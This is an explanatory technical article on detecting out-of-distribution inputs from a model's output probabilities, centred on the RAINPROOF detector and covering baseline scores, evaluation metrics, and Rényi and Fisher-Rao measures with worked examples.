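# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a model's output probabilities

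## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. It is needed because most models produce an output for every input, including unfamiliar ones. A translation system that learned from Spanish sentences will also produce an output for Catalan, a closely related language, without warning the user that the result may be unreliable. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) tested this in *RAINPROOF* with a freely available Spanish-to-English model. The model returned "Ací està la teua bossa" ("Here is your bag") almost unchanged, turned "A Londres hi han molts parcs bonics" ("There are many beautiful parks in London") into "To London hi han molts parcs bonics", and rendered "Açò és un peix" ("This is a fish") as one long run of the letter a.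 A reader can spot these failures at once. But the model translated the proverb "Aquell que menteix, robarà" ("He that will lie, will steal") as "The one who's mindless, he'll steal", which is passable English with the wrong meaning, so a user who knows no Catalan could not catch the error.

A detector warns when an input is out of distribution, which the model does not do on its own. RAINPROOF, the detector the paper is named after, uses the probabilities that the model computes while producing its answer. It measures how far those probabilities are from a reference for normal behavior and flags the input if the distance is too large.

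### In-distribution inputs and kinds of shift

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, give the standard formal statement. P is the probability distribution that produced the training data, and Q is some other distribution over the same space of inputs. In use, the model receives a mixture of the two. Each input has a hidden label, 0 if it came from P (in-distribution, or IN) and 1 if it came from Q (out-of-distribution, or OOD), and the detector has to recover that label from the input alone.

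The definition is only as precise as our knowledge of P. For a model that translates one language pair, P is easy to identify, and Darrin and colleagues chose their translation models partly because the developers had also released the training sets. They considered it "more hazardous" to define an OOD language for a multilingual model. With general-purpose language models, P is often whatever the deployer treats as normal. For a customer-service chatbot, P is customer-service conversations, regardless of what the underlying model was trained on.

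Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that even extremely large models are limited by their training data and can give confident wrong answers to rare or unfamiliar inputs. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), large language models tolerate mild shifts because their training data is broad, but they can degrade abruptly when the text switches to another language or to highly specialized jargon. Darrin and colleagues say that models typically cover around 100 of the world's 7,000 languages.

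Inputs can depart from P in several ways. One is a change of language, as in the Catalan case. Another is a change of subject domain, where the language stays the same but the topic, vocabulary or style differs. Darrin and colleagues tested this by taking models whose normal input was Tatoeba, a collection of short example sentences, and giving them parliamentary proceedings and medical texts. A third is an input from a new class, one missing from the fixed list of labels a classifier chooses from. For example, a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" has no correct label for a picture of an airplane.

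*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) describes the last two kinds in the same terms, by dividing an input's features into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift, because words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" still appear while "book" replaces "movie". A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant is a semantic shift. The distinction matters for any detector that uses a classifier's output probabilities, because those probabilities describe the label, and background features by definition carry no information about it.

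Image researchers mostly use different terms. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call a change that preserves the label, such as replacing photographs with cartoons, a covariate shift. They call the arrival of new classes a semantic shift, which is "near" or "far" depending on how closely the new inputs resemble the old ones. Yang and colleagues add concept shift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. For example, the answer to "Which team does Messi play for?" changes when he transfers. A detector that inspects only the question has nothing unusual to find, so OOD detection mostly can't address this kind of staleness.

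Several related fields have similar names, and researchers often use the terms interchangeably. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates them by their set-up. Open-set recognition trains on some of a dataset's classes and tests on all of them. Novelty detection is the extreme case, with a single known class. Anomaly detection allows for abnormal examples in the training data.

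### From logits to output probabilities

A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The result is the output distribution. The temperature T is a positive number, normally 1. For three classes with logits 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the order is the same but the distribution is flatter.

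Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, measures this flatness. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest, at log K, when all K classes are equally likely. In the example, using natural logarithms, entropy rises from 0.44 at T = 1 to 0.83 at T = 2, out of a maximum of 1.10. Temperature is worth tuning because it changes how strongly a detector's score responds to the unlikely classes, though it adds no information about the input.

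The simplest baseline detector, maximum softmax probability, uses the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that this probability tended to be lower for OOD inputs than for inputs the classifier got right. This makes it useful for comparing many inputs, but it is misleading as a measure of confidence on a single input. The exponential in softmax magnifies small differences between logits, so nearly flat distributions are rare even for nonsense inputs. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

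A text generator writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the input text and the tokens it has written so far to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax, and chooses the next token from the resulting distribution. It repeats this until it produces an end marker. A translation of twelve tokens therefore yields about twelve output distributions, while a classifier yields one per input. Each distribution covers a vocabulary that Darrin and colleagues describe as two orders of magnitude larger than the usual number of classes. Each also depends on the tokens before it, so an early mistake affects all later distributions. A detector has to condense the sequence of distributions into a single number, which the methods in *RAINPROOF* do by averaging over the steps.

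### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

That single number is the anomaly score, a(x), and a higher value means that the input x is more likely OOD. The detector flags x if a(x) exceeds a threshold γ. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more normal ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mainly use two metrics, which a toy set of ten inputs is enough to explain.

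| Inputs | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|
| Five IN | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 |
| Five OOD | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |

The first metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of IN inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random IN input, with ties counted as half. The toy set has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The OOD input scores higher in 23 of them, and the other two pair the IN input at 0.7 with the OOD inputs at 0.5 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

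The second metric, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. Catching at least 95% of five inputs means catching all five, so the threshold must be just below 0.5. One of the five IN inputs scores above that, at 0.7, so FPR95 is 20%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the OOD inputs that look most normal. Suppose the OOD input at 0.5 had scored 0.15 instead. AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.80. To catch that input, the threshold would have to drop below 0.15, so four of the five IN inputs would trigger false alarms and FPR95 would rise from 20% to 80%. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore be nearly useless to someone who needs to catch almost all OOD inputs.

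AUROC is also limited because it depends only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that some threshold separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, and the gap between their scores may be wide or very narrow.

Readers who compare FPR95 figures across papers also need to check which group counts as "positive". Darrin and colleagues and Arora and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of normal inputs falsely flagged. Many image researchers do the reverse. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of IN images, then report the share of OOD images it also accepts. Applied to the toy set, their rule puts the threshold at 0.7, so the OOD inputs scored 0.5 and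 0.6 pass as normal and "FPR95" is 40%, twice the earlier figure for the same detector and scores. The image benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also take IN as positive. The medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) mixes the two conventions. It nominally treats OOD as positive but fixes the threshold on 95% of the IN data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers don't state their choice.

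AUROC is safe from this confusion. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the positive class while reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. (One misprint may still trip up a careful reader: the appendix to *RAINPROOF* gives AUROC as the probability that the IN input has the higher anomaly score. The values Darrin and colleagues report make sense only the other way round.)

### Levels of access

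Which scores a detector can compute depends on what the model's operator exposes. The operator may expose only the generated text, the text and the output probabilities, or both of these and the internal activations, which are the numbers that the network's hidden layers compute. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these levels black-box, gray-box and white-box, but other papers use the labels differently. Darrin and colleagues call their setting black-box because they don't use internal states, although they need the full output probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) uses "black-box" for access to generated text only and counts token probabilities as white-box access. A detector that uses output probabilities can therefore carry any of the three labels, so it is safer to ask what data it needs.

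For commercial models the middle level is often unavailable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned token log-probabilities, and only for the most likely candidates at each step. Some providers returned five, another returned eight, and the rest returned twenty. Even with twenty values, a score that sums over the whole vocabulary can only be approximated. Google's Gemini returned log-probabilities in version 2.5 Pro but stopped from 3.0 Pro onward, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude has never offered them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has access to all three levels.

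### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Most people who want an OOD detector want it to help them avoid bad outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel separated two problems: predicting whether the model will make an error on an input, and predicting whether the input came from a different distribution. Unfamiliar inputs do cause errors, as the Catalan sentences show, but not always. The same Spanish-to-English model translated "Austràlia no és Àustria" as "Austràlia is not Austria", which is correct except for one accent. Models also make many mistakes on ordinary inputs.

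Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that OOD benchmarks test whether a detector can identify inputs from a different distribution (the "outlier label"), when the stated purpose is usually to find inputs the classifier gets wrong (the "failure label"). Under the usual protocol, a detector gets credit for accepting an in-distribution input even if the classifier gets it wrong. They accept the outlier label where there is no underlying task, as in pure anomaly detection, but want detectors to be judged on finding failures wherever there is a classifier.

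Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on short film reviews, and it was right 93.8% of the time on new reviews of the same kind. On Yelp reviews of businesses, which are OOD by any reasonable definition, it was right 94.4% of the time. A detector with a perfect AUROC on this pair could reject every Yelp review, but it would then discard answers that were slightly more accurate than the ones it kept.

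## Which standard scores serve as baselines?

Darrin and colleagues compared RAINPROOF with simpler existing scores. Maximum softmax probability, energy and sequence likelihood come from the model's last layer. Mahalanobis distance uses internal activations, and COMET is a separate model that grades translations. Two more scores from image research, ODIN and MaxLogit, help explain what temperature and logits contribute. In the formulas below, a minus sign turns confidence into an anomaly score where necessary.

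### Maximum softmax probability

Written as an anomaly score, maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

a_MSP(x) = −max_k p_k

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) in a 2016 paper that, according to Salehi and colleagues, coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Training rewards a classifier for giving a high probability to the correct class of each training example. An unfamiliar input usually has fewer of the features that point to any one class, so its top probability tends to be lower. Hendrycks and Gimpel also showed that a detector doesn't necessarily need to model how probable each input is. An ordinary classifier, which only estimates the probability of each label given the input, can be enough. Five years later, Salehi and colleagues still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was hard to beat.

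Its weakness is that it ignores every probability except the largest. Consider two output distributions over five classes:

- (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0)
- (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.6 for both (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), but their entropies are about 0.67 and 1.23 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). In a text generator, the first distribution might occur when two synonyms fit a sentence almost equally well, which is normal. The second has one moderately likely option and no clear alternative.

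Darrin and colleagues criticize MSP for this reason. Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried a score that uses all the probabilities, the divergence of the output from the uniform distribution, and found that its results closely tracked those of MSP. But their image classifiers had at most 100 classes, far fewer than the number of tokens in a text generator's vocabulary, so the two scores may differ more for text generation.

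### ODIN and temperature

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, is MSP with two changes. The first is a high temperature, up to T = 1000:

a_ODIN(x) = −max_i exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature keeps the classes in the same order for any one input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. Suppose a classifier has the classes dog, cat, car and truck. A photograph of a dog gets logits of 8, 7, 0 and 0, because dogs look like cats but not like vehicles. An OOD image gets 4, 1, 1 and 1. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.73 for the dog and 0.87 for the OOD image, so MSP wrongly scores the OOD image higher. At T = 10 they are 0.36 and 0.31, so the dog correctly scores higher.

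Liang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for high temperatures. With N classes, the top probability is roughly

1 / (N − G₁/T + G₂/(2T²))

where G₁ is the sum of the gaps between the top logit and each of the others, and G₂ is the sum of the squares of those gaps. In-distribution images tend to have a larger G₁, which raises the top probability and so helps the detector. But among images with similar G₁, they also tend to have a larger G₂, which lowers it. Since G₂ is divided by T², a high temperature shrinks its influence faster than that of G₁. In the example, G₁ is 17 for the dog and 9 for the OOD image. Above a temperature of about 100, Liang and colleagues saw little further gain.

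ODIN's second change is to the input. It moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability, then computes the score on the altered image. This tends to raise the top probability more for in-distribution images, because their gradients are larger. Since this step requires access to the model's parameters, *Igeood* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) classifies ODIN with temperature alone as a black-box method and the full version as gray-box. Text has no direct equivalent of a slightly altered pixel, because tokens are discrete, so temperature carries over to text more easily.

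The temperature T still has to be chosen, and Liang and colleagues tuned it and ε on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset they later tested. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, object that this is often impossible in practice because the OOD inputs aren't known in advance. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. The problem looks more serious for text, where Darrin and colleagues found that changing the temperature affected MSP and energy differently from one dataset to another.

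### MaxLogit and energy

MaxLogit skips softmax and uses the largest logit:

a_MaxLogit(x) = −max_k z_k

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) proposed MaxLogit for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes. With that many classes, several often look alike, and the classifier may divide the probability for an ordinary image among them. If three similar dog breeds each have a logit of 10, none can have a probability above one third, so the image gets a low MSP and looks suspicious, while its MaxLogit is still 10. MaxLogit's advantage over MSP was negligible on a dataset with ten classes and much larger on datasets with hundreds. This matters for text generators because their vocabularies contain many near-synonyms.

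The energy score uses all the logits:

E(x) = −T log Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) takes the energy score from energy-based models, which give each pair of input x and label y a number E(x, y) that is lower when the two fit well. If E(x, y) is set to −z_y, where z_y is the logit for y, the usual formula for turning energies into probabilities becomes softmax, and the input's energy E(x) is the negative log of the softmax denominator. An input with higher energy is more likely to be OOD. Because the largest logit dominates the sum in the denominator when it is far above the others, −E(x) is then close to the MaxLogit score.

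Energy and MSP are closely related. At T = 1,

log max_k p_k = E(x) + max_k z_k

In-distribution inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit. These differences partly cancel in the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so it loses some of the signal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. An in-distribution image had an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number had 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

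The extra signal comes from information that softmax removes. Adding a constant c to every logit lowers the energy by c but doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The table shows this at T = 1 for the dog, the OOD image and a third input whose logits are each 5 higher than the OOD image's.

| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
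|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8, 7, 0, 0 | 0.73 | 8 | −8.31 |
| OOD image | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 4 | −4.14 |
| OOD image, plus 5 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 0.87 | 9 | −9.14 |

The last two inputs have identical output distributions, but energy ranks one as the most anomalous of the three and the other as the most normal. Energy therefore can't be computed from probabilities alone, and neither can MaxLogit. Using log-probabilities in place of logits in the energy formula gives zero for every input at T = 1, because the probabilities sum to one. Darrin and colleagues group energy with the detectors that rely on output probabilities, but computing it requires the logits, which an operator may not expose.

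The training loss does not determine the overall level of the energy, which weakens the theoretical case for using energy as a score. At T = 1, the loss equals E(x, y) − E(x), and adding a constant to every logit changes both terms by the same amount, so the loss stays the same. Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes energy down for the training data, and that energy is therefore "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the inputs. Familiar inputs often do have lower energy, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

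Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that MaxLogit ignores the other logits, while softmax loses the logits' absolute size. They propose LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is ODIN's G₁ divided by N − 1. They present it as keeping information that softmax discards. However, adding a constant to every logit leaves each gap unchanged, and at T = 1 each gap equals the difference between two log-probabilities. LogitGap can therefore be computed from a complete output distribution, unlike energy.

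### Sequence likelihood and perplexity

Text generators have a baseline of their own, the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the output. For an output of n tokens y₁, …, y_n,

a_L(x) = −(1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, so it ranks inputs in the same order and has the same AUROC. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, describe perplexity as the text counterpart of MSP. The two are especially close if the model always writes the most likely token, because both scores then use the same probabilities, though MSP averages them directly and perplexity averages their logarithms.

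Without division by n, every extra token would add to the total, and long outputs would look anomalous whatever they contained. Darrin and colleagues include this division in the body of their paper but omit it from the formula in their appendix. To strengthen this baseline, they fine-tuned the translation model on additional data before computing its likelihoods.

Perplexity can fail as a baseline mainly because it measures how predictable the output is given the input, and an unusual input can have a predictable output. Ren and colleagues trained a summarizer on BBC news and gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Its perplexity was lower on these than on new BBC articles, so a detector using perplexity would have ranked the unfamiliar articles as more normal. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Stock sentences like this may partly explain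 the low perplexity, since they are easy to predict once they have begun.

### Averaging over tokens

Darrin and colleagues adapted MSP and energy to text by computing the score s at each step and taking the mean:

a(x) = (1/n) Σ_t s(p_t)

They call this "the most naive approach". (Their appendix writes MSP and Mahalanobis distance as confidences, so readers who reuse those formulas need to reverse the order of the scores.)

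Averaging MSP over an output can hide a brief drop in confidence. Suppose one four-token output has top probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.7 at every step. Both have an average MSP of 0.7, although the first contains a very uncertain token. Average negative log-likelihood separates them better because the logarithm heavily penalizes very small probabilities. If the model wrote the most likely token each time, the scores are 0.65 and 0.36. The problem with average MSP gets worse in longer outputs, where a single uncertain token has less effect on the mean.

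The Spanish-to-English model translated the Catalan sentence "A en Tom li agrada la tecnologia" ("Tom likes technology") as "Tom li likes technology", with only one word wrong. If the model was uncertain only at that word, averaging over the whole sentence would dilute the signal. Repetition could distort the average in a different way. When the model translated "Açò és un peix" as a long run of the letter a, each further a was probably easy to predict, so the repetition may have raised the model's average confidence.

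Using the worst step instead of the mean would trigger false alarms, because ordinary sentences also contain points where many continuations are reasonable, such as the choice of a name. Darrin and colleagues tried the minimum, the maximum and the standard deviation and found none of them useful. RAINPROOF also averages over tokens, so it has the same problem as the mean.

### Mahalanobis distance

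Lee and colleagues moved the comparison from a classifier's outputs to its internal features. For each class c, they compute the mean μ_c of the feature vectors f(x) of the training examples. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around those means and is the same for all classes. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

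a_M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures distance relative to the normal spread in each direction. If features have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a point 5 units from the mean scores 0.25 along the first axis and 25 along the second.

Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that if each class has Gaussian features with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Other feature distributions can also produce softmax probabilities, so Lee and colleagues say only that a softmax classifier's features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they show that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

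A text generator has no small set of classes from which to compute means, so Darrin and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to the features from the last layer of the encoder, the part of a translation model that processes the input. Ren and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the encoder's features, averaged over the input tokens, and another to features from the decoder, the part that generates the output.

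A single Gaussian describes features poorly when they form several clusters, as they did when Darrin and colleagues plotted their translation models' features in two dimensions. Suppose half of the in-distribution inputs have a feature value near −5 and half near 5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster. The overall mean is then 0 and the variance is 26. An OOD input at 0 gets a distance of 0, the most normal score possible, even though there is almost no training data there. A typical in-distribution input at 5 gets 25/26, or about 0.96. With a separate Gaussian for each cluster, the OOD input would score 25 and the typical one 0.

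Ren and colleagues improve the score by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of web text. This relative Mahalanobis distance is negative when an input is closer to the training domain than to text in general. The change raised AUROC on every dataset they tested except legal texts, which shared many words with the training data. But the method still fits only one Gaussian to each domain, so it does not model the clusters directly.

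### COMET

COMET scores a translation without using the internals of the model that produced it. Older metrics compare a translation with one written by a human. *COMET* (2020) added the source sentence to the comparison, borrowing from quality estimation, which grades translations without a human version. In the design described in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), a multilingual encoder turns each text into one vector per token, a pooling layer combines these into one vector per text, and a further network predicts a quality score. COMET is trained on human judgments, such as direct ratings or the amount of editing a translation needed.

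Darrin and colleagues use COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no human translation, and treat low predicted quality as a sign of an OOD input. This works even when an operator exposes only text. COMET-QE only applies to translation, so they have no COMET results for dialogue.

They found it weak at detecting OOD inputs. Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers don't always coincide, so even a perfect measure of quality would accept "Austràlia is not Austria" and reject a bad translation of ordinary Spanish, and both decisions would lower its AUROC.

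## How is the difference between two probability distributions measured?

Darrin and colleagues use Rényi divergence and Fisher-Rao distance to measure how far an output distribution is from its reference. Both are related to the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence, so this section starts with it. Throughout, p and q are distributions over the same outcomes, which for a text generator are the tokens in its vocabulary, and logarithms are natural. The main worked example has three outcomes, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

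### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The logarithm is positive for outcomes that are more likely under p and negative for outcomes more likely under q. KL averages these values, weighting each outcome by its probability under p. It therefore measures how much evidence a random draw from p gives, on average, that the draw came from p rather than q. In the example, the three weighted values are 0.2355, −0.0811 and −0.0693, which sum to about 0.085. KL is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are identical.

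KL isn't symmetric. Swapping p and q in the example gives 0.092, which is only slightly different, but the gap can be much larger. For r = (0.99, 0.01) and s = (1 − 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹²), KL(r‖s) is 0.220, while KL(s‖r) is 0.010. One draw in a hundred from r produces the second outcome, which is very strong evidence for r because it is almost impossible under s. Draws from s almost never produce it. If s gave the second outcome a probability of exactly zero, KL(r‖s) would be infinite.

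### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergence adds a parameter, the order α, which is positive and different from 1:

D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_i p_i^α q_i^(1−α)

At α = 0.5, each term of the sum is √(p_i q_i). In the example, the terms are 0.592, 0.245 and 0.141, so the sum is 0.978 and the divergence is −2 log 0.978, or about 0.045.

*On Measures of Entropy and Information* (Rényi, 1961) derives the formula from a list of postulates. One is that the information from two independent experiments adds up. Another is that the information in a combined set of outcomes is some kind of mean of the information in its parts. Rényi proved that this mean must be either arithmetic, which gives KL, or exponential, which gives the formula above. KL is also the limit of the formula as α approaches 1, so it counts as Rényi divergence of order 1.

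The standard review, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), shows that Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises and is symmetric only at α = 0.5. When α is 1 or more, the divergence is infinite whenever q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. When α is between 0 and 1, it is infinite only if p and q have no possible outcome in common.

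Two other properties in the review are useful for text generators. The first is additivity. If the steps of an output were independent, the Rényi divergences at each step would add up to the divergence between the two distributions over whole sequences. The steps of a real text generator depend on each other, so additivity only loosely justifies averaging the divergence over tokens. Fisher-Rao distance lacks even this loose justification because it is not additive.

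The second is the data processing inequality, which implies that merging outcomes can't increase the divergence. Merging the second and third outcomes in the example turns p into (0.7, 0.3) and q into (0.5, 0.5), and KL falls from 0.085 to 0.082. This helps when an operator exposes only the twenty most likely tokens. A user can merge all the other tokens into one outcome in both distributions, and the resulting value is never higher than the full divergence. It may be much lower, because merging hides any differences among those tokens.

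### What the order α changes

The table gives the divergence at several orders for the two pairs of distributions used so far. The value at α = ∞ is the limit, which equals the logarithm of the largest ratio p_i / q_i.

| Order α | D_α(p‖q) | D_α(r‖s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 1 (KL) | 0.085 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 18.4 |
| ∞ | 0.336 | 23.0 |

At α = 0.5, p and q differ more than r and s do. At α = 1, r and s differ more, and at α = 2 they are more than a hundred times as far apart as p and q. This happens because the second outcome has a probability of 0.01 under r and almost zero under s. An outcome that is much more likely under the first distribution than under the second greatly increases the divergence at high α, even if it is rare under both, but has little effect at low α. The choice of α can change which of two inputs a detector ranks as more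 anomalous.

The order α also determines how much unlikely tokens count. When q is uniform, the terms of the sum are proportional to p_i^α. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 others have 0.0001 each. At α = 2, the likely token contributes 0.81 and the others contribute 0.00001 in total. At α = 0.5, the likely token contributes 0.95 and the others contribute 10 in total. Darrin and colleagues mention this control over the tail of the distribution when they introduce Rényi divergence, and they later conclude from their experiments that the tail carries information about the text.

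### Fisher-Rao distance

Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path from one distribution to another, where Fisher information determines the length of each small step. Fisher information describes how easily someone could tell two nearby distributions apart from samples. If the probabilities change by small amounts dp_i, the squared length of the step is

Σ_i (dp_i)² / p_i

The same small change in probability therefore adds more to this sum when the outcome is unlikely. It adds fifty times as much for an outcome with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.5.

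Finding a shortest path is usually hard, but Gomes and colleagues show how a change of coordinates makes it simple here. Replace each probability p_i with z_i = 2√p_i. A small change in z_i is then dp_i / √p_i, so the squared length above becomes Σ (dz_i)², which is ordinary Euclidean length. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the squares of the z_i sum to 4, and every distribution lies on a sphere of radius 2. The shortest path along a sphere is an arc whose length is the radius times the angle between the two points. The cosine of that angle is Σ √(p_i q_i), so the distance is

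d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

It is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of π when they have no possible outcome in common. Darrin and colleagues divide it by π so that it runs from 0 to 1:

FR(p, q) = (2/π) arccos Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

In the example, the sum is again 0.978. The angle is 0.210 radians, d is 0.421 and FR is 0.134.

Fisher-Rao is a distance in the strict sense. It is symmetric, and going from p to q through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. KL and Rényi divergence don't generally have these properties, which is why mathematicians call them divergences.

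| Measure | Symmetric? | Largest possible value | From p to q | From q to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | No | Infinite | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| Rényi, α = 0.5 | Yes | Infinite | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | No | Infinite | 0.151 | 0.188 |
| Fisher-Rao, scaled | Yes | 1 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

The same change in the logits can produce a much smaller Fisher-Rao distance when the classifier is already almost certain, so two confident outputs can be very close together even if their logits differ a lot. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, use the distance to train classifiers that resist deliberately altered inputs, and they work out a formula for two classes. If the gap between the two logits grows from 0 to 2, the formula gives a distance of 0.87. If the gap grows from 8 to 10, the distance is only 0.02.

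### Why Fisher-Rao and Rényi at α = 0.5 give the same ranking

The same sum appears in both formulas. Call it B, for the Bhattacharyya coefficient, its usual name in statistics:

B = Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no possible outcome in common. The two measures are then

D_0.5 = −2 log B

FR = (2/π) arccos B

D_0.5 and FR both fall whenever B rises, so each can be computed from the other without knowing p or q. If one pair of distributions is further apart than another by D_0.5, it is also further apart by FR. A detector that makes one comparison per input therefore has the same AUROC and FPR95 with either measure, provided the temperature is the same.

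The rankings can differ once a detector averages over tokens. For example, one two-token output might have B values of 0.9 and 0.1, while another has 0.5 at both steps.

| Output | B at each step | Mean D_0.5 | Mean FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.41 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.67 |

The first output is further from the reference under Rényi divergence, but the second is further under Fisher-Rao (FR). As B approaches zero, −2 log B grows without limit while FR approaches 1, so a single extreme step influences the Rényi average much more than the FR average.

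For scoring without reference examples, Darrin and colleagues recommend the Rényi divergence with α = 0.5. At that value, any difference from Fisher-Rao must come from averaging over tokens or from using another temperature. With a reference set, RAINPROOF first averages the output distributions and then finds the closest stored one, a step known as information projection. This leaves no scores to average afterwards, so Rényi at α = 0.5 and Fisher-Rao must rank all inputs identically. If their results differ in that setting, the cause is a different α or temperature, not the geometry of Fisher-Rao.

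### How Fisher-Rao relates to KL

Gomes and colleagues quote an inequality from Picot and colleagues that links the unscaled Fisher-Rao distance d to KL:

1 − cos(d/2) ≤ ½ KL(p‖q)

This inequality follows from the earlier results. The left side is 1 − B, because cos(d/2) = B. For any B between 0 and 1, 1 − B is at most −log B, which is half of D_0.5. D_0.5 is at most KL, because Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises. In the example, the left side is 0.022 and the right side is 0.043.

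A small KL therefore guarantees a small Fisher-Rao distance, but the reverse isn't true. If s gave its second outcome a probability of exactly zero, KL(r‖s) would be infinite, while the scaled Fisher-Rao distance would be only 0.064.

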